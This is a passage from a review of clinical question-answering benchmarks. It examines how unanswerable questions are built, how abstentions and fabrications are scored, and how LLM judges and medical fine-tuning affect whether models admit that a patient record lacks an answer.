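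*ClinTraceBench* avoids this problem by starting with events that *are* on the list. Its source is MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. A language model turns a patient's coded events into a long dialogue between patient and clinician, and a program tracks which events the dialogue leaves out. The unanswerable questions are about these omitted events. One is about the patient's potassium on a particular date. In the woman's case, the equivalent would be a potassium result that is in the hospital's database but not in her September letter.

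The wording of an unanswerable question barely hints that the answer is missing, because the test also includes questions about laboratory values that the dialogue does contain. A program also rejects any question whose text reveals the answer. The questions are slightly artificial, since somebody who asks for the potassium level on an exact date presumably knows that a test took place. They also cover a narrow range, with 1,147 of the 1,500 about laboratory results and none about reasons, such as why a doctor stopped a drug.

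Test-makers have still more control when they also generate the documents, as in the RIKER test. For the woman in the example, a database row would list "amlodipine" under medicine and leave the dose blank. A program would write her letters from the filled fields, and each blank would provide an unanswerable question. In principle, the test-maker knows what information the letters will lack before they are written.

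That guarantee holds only while the text matches the database. Text assembled from templates reads stiffly, so test-makers often ask a language model to rewrite it. Andrew did this, instructing the model to preserve every fact, date and temporal relation. In a later check of 1,000 of the rewritten notes, 139 were judged to have lost the timing information, and a passage that still held it could be confirmed in only 482. Adding information would be worse for a test of fabrication. If the rewriting model adds a typical dose of amlodipine, the question about her dose becomes answerable, and a model that correctly copies the dose from the letter is marked wrong. *ClinTraceBench* checked its dialogues for invented values, drugs and codes, and 99.8% to 100% passed.

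Templates can also leave shortcuts to the right answer. In Andrew's notes, a rule that used only which event came first in the text and how many day numbers it contained got the order right 65.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common answer. The main weakness of generated records, however, is their limited realism. Half of Andrew's notes have about 33 words or fewer, and *ClinTraceBench* acknowledges that its dialogues may not reproduce the ambiguity, repetition and missing documentation of real clinical text.

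Of the automatic methods, having a language model write near-misses probably produces the most natural questions. The model that writes them for *MedLoCoMo* keeps the topic and form of an ordinary question but changes it just enough that the record no longer supports an answer. For the two letters, this would change "Which bone did she break?" to "Which wrist did she break, left or right?", and "What did she receive for her pneumonia?" to "Which antibiotic did she receive?" A GP might well ask either of the new questions, and neither looks like a trick.

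However, this method gives the weakest assurance that the answer is missing, because it relies on a language model to judge whether the record contains it, which is the same judgement that the test measures. The automatic checks in *MedLoCoMo* confirm that each of these questions has the standard "not answerable" entry in the answer key, but not that the entry is correct. Half of the questions carry a further risk because the model wrote each of them from a single hospital admission, while the tested model receives the patient's whole history. Another admission might therefore contain the answer unless the question specifies the dates.

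Near-miss questions may also have a recognisable style, perhaps because they are more specific than the answerable ones. An easy way to test this would be to repeat Wagner's check on general questions, which used a classifier given only the questions' words.

### Questions from people who had not seen the record

All of these methods start with somebody who knows what the record contains. But clinicians usually ask because they don't know, and the record doesn't answer some of their questions. Collecting questions asked this way is the most realistic approach. The best-known clinical example is RadQA, a 2022 set of questions about radiology reports.

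When doctors request a scan, they write a short referral giving the reason. Physicians wrote RadQA's questions from these referrals without seeing the radiologist's reports, and the answers were taken from the reports afterwards. *Give me Some Hard Questions* (2024) considers RadQA the highest-quality set of clinical questions available, partly because the answers could not influence the question-writers. RadQA covers 1,009 reports on 100 patients. According to a review, *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records* (2023), 1,754 of RadQA's 6,148 questions have no answer in the report.

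In the example, the test-maker might tell a GP only that the woman went to hospital after a fall. The GP might ask "Did they scan her head?" and "Is she on a blood thinner?", and the letters contain neither answer. Nobody designed these questions to be unanswerable, so their wording is less likely to contain clues that they are. However, a person has to read the whole document for every question, which is feasible with a radiology report of a few hundred words but not with the median emergency chart in Wisconsin.

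A question marked unanswerable may still be answerable by inference. RadQA, for example, marks a question about gallbladder stones as unanswerable from a report that describes a bile duct stone after a cholecystectomy, the operation that removes the gallbladder. A doctor could reasonably reply that the patient has no gallbladder and therefore no stones in it. RadQA leaves little room for that reply because it requires answers in the exact words of the report.

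In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) put RadQA's 614 test questions to 13 recent models. The models answered between 11.7% and 26.0% of the 154 unanswerable questions, so models fabricate answers even to questions that nobody designed to trick them.

Many earlier clinical question sets had no unanswerable questions because their makers started from the answers. emrQA, from 2018, built its questions from facts that experts had already marked in clinical notes. MIMIC-QA, from 2021, had 1,287 questions on 36 discharge summaries. *Give me Some Hard Questions* notes that all of the MIMIC-QA questions are answerable and that a machine generated most of them from the answers. RxWhyQA, a later set of questions about why a patient received a drug, does include unanswerable ones. The table compares the sets for which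 both counts are available.

| Test | Questions | Unanswerable | Share | Where the unanswerable questions come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-QA | 1,287 | 0 | 0% | None included |
| RadQA | 6,148 | 1,754 | 28.5% | Physicians who had not seen the report |
| *ClinTraceBench* | 6,271 | 1,500 | 23.9% | Coded events that the dialogue leaves out |
| *MedLoCoMo* | 17,892 | 5,964 | 33.3% | Near-misses written by a model |

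Other researchers collected real questions about databases instead of notes. *EHRSQL* (2023) began with a poll at a university hospital about the questions staff often ask of patient data. The task was to translate each question into SQL, a language for searching databases. Some questions did not fit the two public databases in the study, and the researchers kept those as unanswerable. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024) describes a competition that moved to newer data and added more unanswerable questions.

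It is much easier to prove that information is missing from a database than from discharge letters. *KU-DMIS at EHRSQL 2024* (2024), an account of the system that came fourth, says a question may be unanswerable because the structure of the database rules it out or because the database doesn't hold the information. A test-maker can check a list of columns to confirm that no table has one for which wrist a patient broke. But the question is then unanswerable for every patient, so a model needs to learn only the structure of the database, whereas with discharge letters it has to read each patient's record to find out whether the answer is there.

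Models still fabricate under these easier conditions. In *M3* (2025), a system using gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model, abstained on 69 of 100 unanswerable questions from the 2024 competition. It answered 15 from general knowledge. For the other 16, it searched the database and misrepresented the data, usually after matching the question to the wrong part of the database.

### Invented drugs and missing facts

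Tests of medical knowledge sometimes use a similar trap. Med-HALT, a 2023 test of hallucination in medical models, includes fake medical questions to see whether a model answers them as if they were real. An invented drug has no correct dose, so any dose the model gives is false for every patient. Ideally, the model would reply that the drug doesn't exist. Warfarin, however, is a real drug, and the model can only find out whether the woman's letters mention it by reading them.

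The Medical Hallucination Benchmark (MHB) contains both kinds of question. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions that sound relevant to a published case report but that the text can't answer. Some are unanswerable in the ordinary sense, because they ask for the result of a test that the report never mentions. One marking rule, for example, requires the model being tested to reply that the report has no information on a PET scan. Other questions refer to invented things, such as a tumour index called "CRHI", which the model should refuse to accept as real.

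MHB doesn't report a separate result for missing information. It sorts its traps into 14 types and puts questions about an unmentioned test under "non-existent entity", along with invented drugs and diseases. Its headline hallucination rates range from 29.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 59.0% for Qwen3-235B. These rates also cover outdated guidelines, unsafe advice and conversations containing deliberately misleading statements, so they don't show how often models invent answers that a patient record does not contain. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

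It is unclear whether models find traps harder when they use real drugs or invented ones. The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested that unfamiliar names leave a model's default refusal in place, so a model might be less likely to make up an answer about an invented drug than about warfarin. Yet in MHB's conversations, invented entities were among the traps that models failed most often. Those conversations build up to each trap with misleading context, which may explain the difference. To compare the two directly, test-makers could ask the same question about the same record twice, once with a real drug and once with an invented one.

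### How often checks find faulty questions

Because every method can mislabel a question, the quality of a test depends on who checks the labels and how. Published checks vary a good deal. For *ClinTraceBench*, the researchers read 370 questions by hand and found four faults. Three were among the sample's 50 unanswerable questions, a rate of 6%. The researchers attribute these to templated wording, so these faults may not mean that the dialogue contained the answer.

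Reviewers of *MedLoCoMo* checked about 300 questions of all types, including whether the unanswerable ones really had no answer, and found no faults. If about a third of these were unanswerable, as in the full test, the reviewers checked roughly 100 unanswerable questions. Finding no faults in 100 means the true fault rate could still be up to about 3%, or about 180 of the 5,964 unanswerable questions in the full test. The lack of faults is also surprising, given that 44% of deletions failed in Fox and colleagues' study. Much of the difference is probably because writing a new question is easier than erasing a fact, but the reviewers may also have missed answers in histories that average about 74,500 tokens.

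MHB had the most elaborate review. One of sixty physicians assessed each item, another verified the assessment, and two more joined if the first two disagreed. The model then rewrote the rejected items. Lu and colleagues don't report how many items the physicians rejected, so we can't tell how reliable the model was at writing items.

A language model can help check that a record lacks the answer if the test-maker asks it about a specific fact. Fox and colleagues had models score a complete note and a copy with a fact removed. The models gave the incomplete copy a lower score only 50% to 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They did better when they checked the note for each fact on a list. A test-maker knows which fact should be missing, so "Does this record mention a dose of amlodipine?" is a better check than "Is anything missing?" The main risk is that a model reports a fact as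 absent when it is present. The two list-based methods made this error on 2.7% and 6.2% of complete notes.

Small rates of labeling error matter more as models improve. In Sinha and McDonald's experiment, the model that fabricated least, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 18 of RadQA's 154 unanswerable questions. If 5% of those labels were wrong, the report would contain answers to about eight of them, and nearly half of the model's apparent fabrications could be correct. Sinha and McDonald acknowledge that the labels are imperfect, and no radiologist reviewed the answers in their study.

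## How are the replies scored, and what can a score hide?

Even with a perfect answer key, one percentage can't describe how a model handles gaps in a record, because the model can err by fabricating an answer or by abstaining when the record contains one. A model that abstains more often will tend to fabricate less but miss more of the answers in the record.

### Five outcomes and the measures built from them

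If the record contains the answer, a model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or falsely abstain. If the record does not contain the answer, the model can correctly abstain or fabricate one. The table shows how often each of these five outcomes occurs for two imaginary models on 100 questions, 30 of them unanswerable, along with the usual measures calculated from those counts. The last column shows the results for a program that replies "not in the record" to every question.

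| | Eager model | Cautious model | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (R) | 60 | 48 | 0 |
| Wrong answers (W) | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| False abstentions (F) | 2 | 19 | 70 |
| Correct abstentions (C) | 15 | 27 | 30 |
| Fabrications (X) | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Abstention accuracy, C / (C + X) | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Fabrication rate, X / (C + X) | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| False abstention rate, F / (R + W + F) | 3% | 27% | 100% |
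| Abstention precision, C / (C + F) | 88% | 59% | 30% |
| Abstention F1, 2C / (2C + F + X) | 64% | 71% | 46% |
| Combined score, (R + C) / 100 | 75% | 75% | 30% |

*Abstention precision* is the share of a model's abstentions that are correct. Clinicians need this figure to judge how far to trust a reply of "the record does not say." The cautious model abstains 46 times, but the answer is in the record in 19 of those cases, so its abstention precision is 59%. *Abstention recall* is usually another name for abstention accuracy, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

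The two models have the same combined score, though the eager one fabricates five times as often and the cautious one withholds more than a quarter of the answers that the record contains. The combined score treats an invented dose and a needless "not in the record" as equally bad. If each wrong or fabricated answer instead loses three points, the penalty derived earlier for a 75% confidence threshold, the eager model's 23 such answers lower its score from 75 to 6, while the cautious model's six lower its score to 57.

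Precision also depends on the mix of questions. If only 5 questions in 100 were unanswerable and the cautious model's two error rates stayed the same, it would abstain correctly about 4.5 times and falsely about 26 times. Its precision would fall from 59% to 15%. Precision on a test full of unanswerable questions is therefore a poor estimate of precision on a ward where most questions have answers. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which pools 20 collections of questions, reports precision but concentrates on recall, because the models it tested generally had high precision. Concentrating on recall is reasonable for models like the eager one, but it would make the cautious one look better than it is.

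Names for these measures vary from paper to paper. The false abstention rate is called the "over-abstention rate" in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) and the "False-Unknown rate" in *Abstain-R1* (2026). *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test on Arctic science, can mislead readers more seriously because it uses "abstention accuracy" for the overall rate of answering correctly or abstaining when necessary. By that definition, both imaginary models have an abstention accuracy of 75%, not 50% and 90%. Its "abstention recall" also counts wrong answers to answerable questions against the model. If those answers are added to the denominator, the eager model's recall falls from 50% to 39% (15 out of 38) and the cautious model's from 90% to 82% (27 out of 33).

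### What always abstaining earns

A program that always declines to answer would score 100% on unanswerable questions, so *ClinTraceBench* uses scores on those questions only to compare models with one another. But a model could still rank high because it often declines to answer questions of any kind, so readers also need its score on questions that have answers.

On a mixed test, the program's combined score is simply the share of questions that are unanswerable. *MedLoCoMo* has 11,928 answerable questions and 5,964 unanswerable ones, and reports a combined figure called Score. If J is the percentage of answerable questions that a model gets right, according to an LLM judge, and Acc is its abstention accuracy, then

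Score = (11,928 × J + 5,964 × Acc) / 17,892 = (2 × J + Acc) / 3.

GPT-5.1 has a J of 64.2 and an Acc of 90.2. The formula gives (2 × 64.2 + 90.2) / 3, or 72.9, which matches the published 72.8 allowing for rounding in the inputs. The program that always abstains has an Acc of 100, but its J is 0 because the judge's instructions give no credit for abstaining on an answerable question. Its Score is 100/3, or about 33.

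Six of the thirteen models in the main comparison score less than that. One of them, Gemma3-4B, answered 18.6% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 0.7% of the unanswerable ones. Its Score was 12.6, less than half what a program that never opened a record would get. *MedLoCoMo* warns that heavy abstention can raise Score and reports the components beside it, so Score is misleading mainly when quoted alone.

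*Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (2026) describes a real system that behaves almost like the imaginary program. The system looks up answers in a structured store of facts, and its final test had 130 general questions, 35 of them unanswerable. It abstained on 34 of those 35 and scored 0.94 on the paper's "precision measure", but it also abstained on 93 of the 95 answerable questions and got only one right. By the formula in the table, its abstention precision was 34 out of 127, or 27%. Since 27% of all the questions were unanswerable, a user could learn nothing from an abstention about whether the store held the answer. The paper prints the near-zero accuracy next to the 0.94.

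A simple way to catch this is to subtract the false abstention rate from abstention accuracy. The result is called Youden's J, which is unrelated to the J in *MedLoCoMo*'s formula. The eager model scores 47 points and the cautious one 63. A model that always abstains scores 100 − 100 = 0, and so does one that never abstains or decides by tossing a coin.

*I-CALM* (2026) uses Youden's J for general-knowledge questions, but it decides differently which abstentions are justified. After each abstention, the researchers make the model give its best guess, and they count the abstention as justified if the guess is wrong. This method wouldn't suit patient records. If the woman takes 5 mg of amlodipine and the model guesses 5 mg, it would lose credit for abstaining, even though the letters don't give her dose.

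### Multiple choice and free text

All these formulas work only if the marker can tell an abstention from an answer. Multiple choice makes that easy. If a test asked for the dose of amlodipine and offered 2.5 mg, 5 mg, 10 mg and "not in the record", a program would only have to read the chosen letter. When *ClinTraceBench* re-marked its multiple-choice questions with a more lenient program, none of the accuracy figures changed.

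The drawback is that the fourth option signals to the model that the record may not contain the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding "Unknown" to the choices raised abstention by 34.5 percentage points. Changing true-or-false questions to lettered options had a far smaller effect, so the format alone doesn't explain the rise.

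The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with irrelevant words, such as "Triangular" and "Cerulean". Most of the effect remained, with an average change of 2.5 points and a maximum of 6.2. Picking "Cerulean" does not show that a model has detected missing evidence. The model may be using any odd option to reject the others, so some abstentions on a multiple-choice test may come from how the choices are set up rather than from the record.

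A model may also get different results on two clinical tests that word this option differently. *CLEAR* (2026) gave 17 models medical questions with three wrong answers and an option to avoid them, such as "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". Adding "I don't know" to questions that already offered "None of the above" changed the models' behaviour inconsistently, and often illogically, across three sets of questions.

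Free text is more realistic than multiple choice. It also lets the model invent anything, whereas a multiple-choice test can only detect the inventions its author thought of. But a person or program has to decide what each free-text reply means.

### Recognising an abstention

*MedLoCoMo* scores replies to its unanswerable questions against a list of accepted phrases, which includes "cannot be determined" and "not mentioned". A program converts the reply to lower case and removes punctuation and articles. By the published formula, the whole result must then match a phrase on the list. "Not mentioned" passes, but "I looked through both letters and neither one gives a dose for her amlodipine" would fail unless the list included that sentence, and the program would record a fabrication where there was none. A score of zero from this method is hard to interpret, because the model may have answered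 every question or abstained in its own words.

Strict matching can count many abstentions as fabrications. For one way of presenting the record, *ClinTraceBench* found that abstention accuracy rose from 53.5% to 79.1% when a more lenient program rescored the same replies and also accepted long-winded abstentions. More than half of the apparent fabrications had therefore been abstentions. Strict matching penalises wordy models most, so it can change how the models rank as well as their scores.

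A program that is too lenient makes the opposite mistake: it can accept a fabrication because the reply also contains a standard abstention phrase. Examples are "The letters do not mention any kidney problems, so her kidney function is normal" and "The letters do not give a dose, but she takes 5 mg once daily." The reply "The letters do not give a dose; the usual starting dose is 5 mg" is harder to classify, because its second half is general knowledge, not a claim about the patient. A test needs a written rule for such replies, and a search for key phrases can't apply one.

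An LLM judge can in principle identify an abstention because it processes the whole reply. In *AbstentionBench*, the judge receives the question and the reply and answers yes or no to whether the reply is an abstention. *TIAR* (2026), which reused the test with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, reports that the judge was 82.3% accurate against human labels.

Suppose a judge with that accuracy is as likely to mistake an abstention for an answer as the reverse. A model that abstains on 90% of unanswerable questions would be scored as abstaining on 0.9 × 82.3% + 0.1 × 17.7%, or 76%. A model that abstains on 50% would still be scored at 50%. The gap would shrink from 40 points to 26, but the better model would stay ahead. The ranking could be wrong if the judge's mistakes depend on style, for instance if it tends to accept one model's polite hedging as abstention but not another model's blunt "no data".

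Judges can also check whether a model correctly explains why it abstained. One measure in *Abstain-R1* gives credit only if the model abstains and correctly explains what is wrong with the question. OpenAI's o4-mini judges the reply against a reference explanation. For the warfarin question, this would distinguish "the letters do not mention warfarin" from a bare "I don't know", which leaves the clinician unsure whether the letters omit the drug or only the reason for stopping it.

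Judges do not always agree. Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, had two models mark the same replies to questions from *MedLoCoMo*, and the verdicts matched 78.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.575. In 13.2% of cases, the first judge passed a reply that the second failed, and in 8.1% the reverse happened, so changing judges would move the average score by about five points.

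The broad ranking of methods stayed the same when the judge changed, as expected when the gaps are large. But for one model, the best two methods of selecting text from the record scored 62.0% and 61.4%, a difference of six questions in 1,000. Because the judges disagreed on roughly one reply in five, those scores don't show which method is better. Akinrele and colleagues did not check either judge against clinicians, so the study can't show which judge was more accurate.

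### Why judges overlook missing facts

The deletion experiment by Fox and colleagues (August 2026) mainly examined a more specific weakness of LLM judges. The study was about AI scribes, programs that draft a note from a recorded consultation. In three published audits of scribes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors, and companies increasingly rely on LLM judges to check the notes.

The team first needed notes with nothing missing. All 98 clinician-written notes that the team audited differed from the consultation transcript in important ways, with an average of 7 to 11 such differences per note. To repair the notes, the team had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. Three further model checks audited the list, and the team then used it to correct the clinician's note. The consultations came from actors, simulations and written scenarios, so no real patients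 were involved.

The researchers made copies of these clean notes with one error each. The evaluation set contains 293 copies with a fact removed, 202 with a fact added or altered, and 112 clean notes. The judge received the transcript and a note. The eight versions of the judge differed in whether it was asked only if the transcript supported the note or also if anything important was missing, whether it gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it judged the note once or eight times.

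When facts were added or altered, the judges scored the flawed copy below the clean one 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For removed facts, the range was only 50% to 63%. Two of the eight versions showed the same gap when rerun on a Gemini model.

In practice a judge has a single note and no clean copy to compare it with, so the measures that matter are how often it flags a note with an omission and how often it wrongly flags a complete one. The table shows three of the eight versions, followed by the two methods that worked better.

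| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, support only, judged once | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Yes or no, support and completeness, judged eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score, support and completeness, judged eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List of facts, with a separate verdict on each | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists facts and then checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

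The second row shows why a detection rate needs a false alarm rate next to it. That judge caught 42% of the omissions, but mostly because it flagged many notes, including a third of the complete ones.

Fox and colleagues tried to improve the simple judges by rewording the prompt, taking more votes and having a program rewrite the prompt automatically. These changes mostly made the judge flag more or fewer notes, without making it much better at telling complete notes from incomplete ones. Their explanation is that an added sentence gives the judge text to compare with the transcript, whereas a missing one leaves nothing to examine. They cite AbsenceBench, a non-medical test in which models were given both the original and the edited document but detected deletions far less well than insertions. Marking where text had been deleted recovered much of the loss.

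A judge of clinical notes can't use such markers, since placing them would require knowing what was missing. The two better methods check the note against a list of facts drawn from the transcript. The method in the fourth row uses separate steps to extract the facts, discard weak ones, grade the rest by clinical importance and check each against the note. It flags the note if any critical fact is absent, and names the fact. The method in the last row uses a single prompt to have the model list and check the facts. It costs about a tenth as much per note, but it gives only a score, and it worked well only when the model was allowed to reason at greater length.

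Judging each fact separately improved the scoring more than supplying the list of facts did. On a held-out set of notes, a simple judge ranked the incomplete copy lower 57% of the time. Adding the list to its prompt, while still asking for one overall score, raised this to 63%. Asking for a separate present-or-absent verdict on each fact raised it to 79%.

The verdicts also became much less useful when the researchers averaged them. A note had about 38 facts to check, so one missing fact barely changed the average, which was 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for incomplete ones. The system caught 7.6% of omissions when it flagged notes whose average fell below a cut-off, and 20.6% when it flagged any note with a critical fact marked absent. Both methods used the same verdicts and had the same 2.1% rate of false alarms. A combined score can similarly hide a fabricated dose among correct answers.

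Both methods still missed most omissions. When the note repeated the removed fact elsewhere, the fact-by-fact system caught none of 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the false alarm rates rose to 22.4% and 44.2%, so anyone using these methods would have to reset the cut-offs on their own notes. A physician who reviewed ten disagreements sided with the fact-by-fact system over the best simple judge every time, but that physician co-wrote the paper, and the authors' company sells evaluation tools. The main contrast, between additions and omissions, is better supported than the exact rates because it appeared in all eight versions and in a second family of models.

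### Judges and fabricated answers

This weakness does little harm to a test that has a reliable answer key. If the key marks the dose as absent from the letters, the judge only has to decide whether the reply abstains, which it can do from the reply alone. In *MedLoCoMo*, the judge that marks the answerable questions receives the question, the key and the reply, but not the record. It therefore can't detect that a fact is missing from the record, though it doesn't need to. It also can't detect labelling errors in the key, so any such errors affect the score.

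A hospital has no answer key, so a judge would have to compare the reply with the record itself. A fabricated dose such as "5 mg once daily" resembles the added facts in the scribe study. The judge can look for something definite, which is the kind of check that judges did well. However, ranking two copies of a note correctly is easier than catching an error in one. On a separate set of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians, the best of the eight simple judges caught 51.3% of the errors when the cut-off allowed false alarms on 10% of the correct texts. Unlike a hospital's judge, it had no source document to consult.

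The length of the record is a bigger obstacle. Fox and colleagues gave their judges the transcript of one consultation and did not test anything as long as a chart of 359 notes.

Listing the facts in the source helps catch omissions but not fabrications. Adding an invented dose removes none of the genuine facts, so a score that counts how many of them are present stays the same. When the researchers used the fact-by-fact system's average as such a score, it rated the copy with an added or altered fact lower only 66% of the time, which was worse than all eight simple judges. They conclude that a system scored like this needs a second judge to check for unsupported statements. The single prompt got 98% of those pairs right.

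Abstentions are especially hard to score without an answer key, because the judge has to check whether the record really lacks the answer. If the reply is "the letters do not mention diabetes", the judge can search for diabetes and find "No diabetes" in the March letter. If the reply is only "insufficient information", the judge has to work out from the question what to look for. A judge that overlooks the line in the March letter, as the model did, will mark a false abstention as correct.

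## Do models fine-tuned on medical text invent more?

*Medical fine-tuning* is further training of a general model on medical text or questions. Several studies have found that medically fine-tuned models invent answers more often than general models, even though their extra training on clinical writing should help them handle abbreviations and drug names in patient records.

Some of these studies compare a medical model with its *general counterpart*, the comparable model without the extra training. This can show what effect the training had. Others compare medical models with whatever general models were available, often newer and larger ones. Those comparisons may help a hospital choose a model, but they show little about the effect of the training.

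The best evidence that medical fine-tuning itself does harm comes from the LongHealth test and from models released in 2023 and 2024. Newer medical models have compared better with their non-medical counterparts.

### The LongHealth test

LongHealth has 400 multiple-choice questions about 20 fictional patients. *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* (Dada, Koraş and colleagues, 2024) describes LongHealth's three tasks. In the first, the model answers questions from a patient's documents. The second adds unrelated documents to make the input longer. The third, called the missing-answer task here, removes the relevant document and adds an option stating that the information is not available. The inputs average about 5,500 words.

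In the missing-answer task, the added option is always correct, so the score measures abstention accuracy. The task is fairly easy because the remaining documents belong to other patients, as in the example of the man with gallstones, and the extra option is a clue that the answer may be missing. This makes a high score weak evidence that a model abstains reliably, though a low score is still a bad sign.

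### Ten medical models and their general counterparts

Dada and colleagues tested 25 models, 12 of them medical, on six tasks. Besides LongHealth, the tasks included summarising patients' questions, listing a patient's current problems from a note, and assigning discharge summaries ICD-10 codes, the standard codes for diagnoses. The researchers averaged the results separately for short inputs and inputs of more than 1,000 words.

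Some of the medical models had undergone continued pretraining on medical text. Others had undergone supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example questions and answers, followed by training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

According to the paper's abstract, nine of the twelve medical models did worse than their counterparts. The number rises to eleven in a revised version from October 2025, but that includes any model that did worse on at least one task. Based on the averages in the earlier version, eight models did worse on every input length they were tested on. Two did worse on one length and better on the other, and two versions of a model called BioMistral did slightly better on both.

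Two of the twelve models could not accept inputs as long as LongHealth's, so the table gives the change for the other ten, in percentage points. The exam column shows the change on medical exam questions and similar tests, which Dada and colleagues collected from earlier reports where available. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

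| Medical model | General counterpart | Exam questions | Missing-answer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | +4.13 | +4.15 |
| BioMistral-7B-DARE | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | +4.57 | +0.95 |
| Internist.ai 7B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | – | +45.55 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −0.63 | −40.05 |
| Med42-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.47 | −12.70 |
| Aloe-8B-Alpha | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +2.21 | −22.55 |
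| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | +1.46 | −28.80 |
| Med42-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | +2.80 | −79.15 |
| Meditron3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | – | −52.15 |
| Meditron3-70B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | – | −54.60 |

All seven models built on Llama got worse at abstaining, and all three built on Mistral got better. Four of the seven Llama models had improved on exam questions, so a developer who looked only at exam scores would have missed their decline in abstaining.

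The paper reports a very large fall in OpenBioLLM-8B's score but gives two inconsistent figures for it. The table gives a fall of 40.05 points, while the text gives a fall from 56.25 to 1.55, which is 54.70 points.

Med42-70B did worst, scoring 79.15 points below its general counterpart, so it can have abstained on at most about 21% of the questions. OpenBioLLM-70B started from the same general model and scored 50 points higher than Med42-70B. Among the three models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, Med42's score fell least and OpenBioLLM's fell most. "Medical fine-tuning" is evidently too broad a category to explain these results, and knowing which developer's training method was used doesn't predict them either.

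### Fabricated answers and unreadable ones

Dada and colleagues treat a low score on the missing-answer task as a sign of frequent hallucination, but a model can also score badly because the marking program can't parse its reply. They report that poorly performing models often failed to follow the required answer format, particularly on LongHealth, and that medical models tended to repeat the same sequence without reaching a conclusion. A repetitive reply contains no abstention, but it isn't a fabrication either.

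A score of 1.55% is suspiciously low, because a model picking at random from six options, for example, would abstain correctly about 17% of the time. OpenBioLLM-8B must have either systematically avoided the extra option or given many replies that the program couldn't credit.

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of this marking problem in preliminary runs of *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical tests. Models lost credit for correct answers in the wrong format, and small models and medical models were more likely than others to ignore the formatting instructions. The researchers wrote a more tolerant marking program, which accepts a letter, the full text of an option or both. A strict program would have made medical models look worse than they were, much as strict matching penalised wordy models in *ClinTraceBench*.

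But unreadable replies probably don't explain everything. A model that could no longer give readable answers should have failed all three LongHealth tasks, including those where the record contains the answer. The averages for long inputs allow a rough check of this. They combine LongHealth with two other sets of questions, and the paper's averaging rule implies that the three LongHealth tasks count equally toward the LongHealth score.

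If Meditron3-70B had lost 54.6 points on every LongHealth task, its average across the three long-input sets would have fallen by 18.2 points (54.6/3), unless it had improved on the other two sets. The average fell by only 8.5 points. For Med42-70B, the same calculation gives a fall of 26.4 points, but the actual fall was 15.1. Both models must therefore have kept much of their ability to answer questions from a record while losing most of their ability to abstain. This is more dangerous than a general breakdown because the model still appears to work.

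By this check, OpenBioLLM-70B and Aloe-8B may simply have become worse at LongHealth in general. OpenBioLLM-70B's average fell by 10.5 points, close to the 9.6 that an equal loss on all three tasks would predict. Aloe-8B's average fell by 8.7 points, compared with a predicted 7.5. A marking fault that affected only the extra option could also produce the pattern in Meditron3-70B and Med42-70B, and the published scores can't rule that out.

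### Possible explanations

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so training on new material can damage older abilities. Medical training might weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, including the instruction to choose "not available" when the record has no answer. The loops, format errors and ICD-10 results all fit this explanation. All seven Llama-based medical models produced a smaller share of real codes than their counterparts, by 5 to 49 percentage points. Models with low scores often made each new code by counting up from the previous one.

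Other studies have found similar damage. *Med-HEAL* (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations by giving five models relevant examples and having them criticise their own answers. BioMistral gained little. It could not follow the instruction to point out a mistake, and often produced unrelated biomedical text, probably left over from its fine-tuning. Warner and colleagues found that Baichuan-M3, a much newer medical model, appeared to have lost the ability to use a calculator or run code, which its general counterpart could do.

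BioMistral-7B-DARE offers a small test of whether forgetting explains why medical models fail to abstain. Its developers merged the medical model's parameters with those of the original instruction-following model. If forgetting were the whole explanation, restoring the lost abilities this way should also restore abstention. The merged model did better than plain BioMistral on average, for both short and long inputs, but it scored 3.2 points lower on the missing-answer task, or about 13 questions in 400. That difference is too small to mean much, but the result doesn't support the idea that forgotten instructions are the main cause.

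Another explanation is that medical training sets teach a model that every question has an answer. Developers often use exam questions because they are plentiful and easy to mark. One collection in *Medmarks*, MedMCQA, has more than 180,000 training questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Warner and colleagues trained a small general model partly on MedMCQA as a demonstration. The model earned a point for choosing the correct option and had nothing to gain by declining to choose, as in the marking schemes that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

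Some of these exam questions reward a model for answering without the evidence. A practising physician reviewed samples from four collections for *Medmarks* and found questions that nobody could answer as written. One, from a set based on US licensing exams, describes a 63-year-old man with chest pain, states that "An ECG is shown", and asks for the next step in management, but includes no ECG. Another asks about a missing photograph of a patient's nails. The answer key still marks one option as correct, so a model trained on such questions learns to produce an answer when the information it needs is missing.

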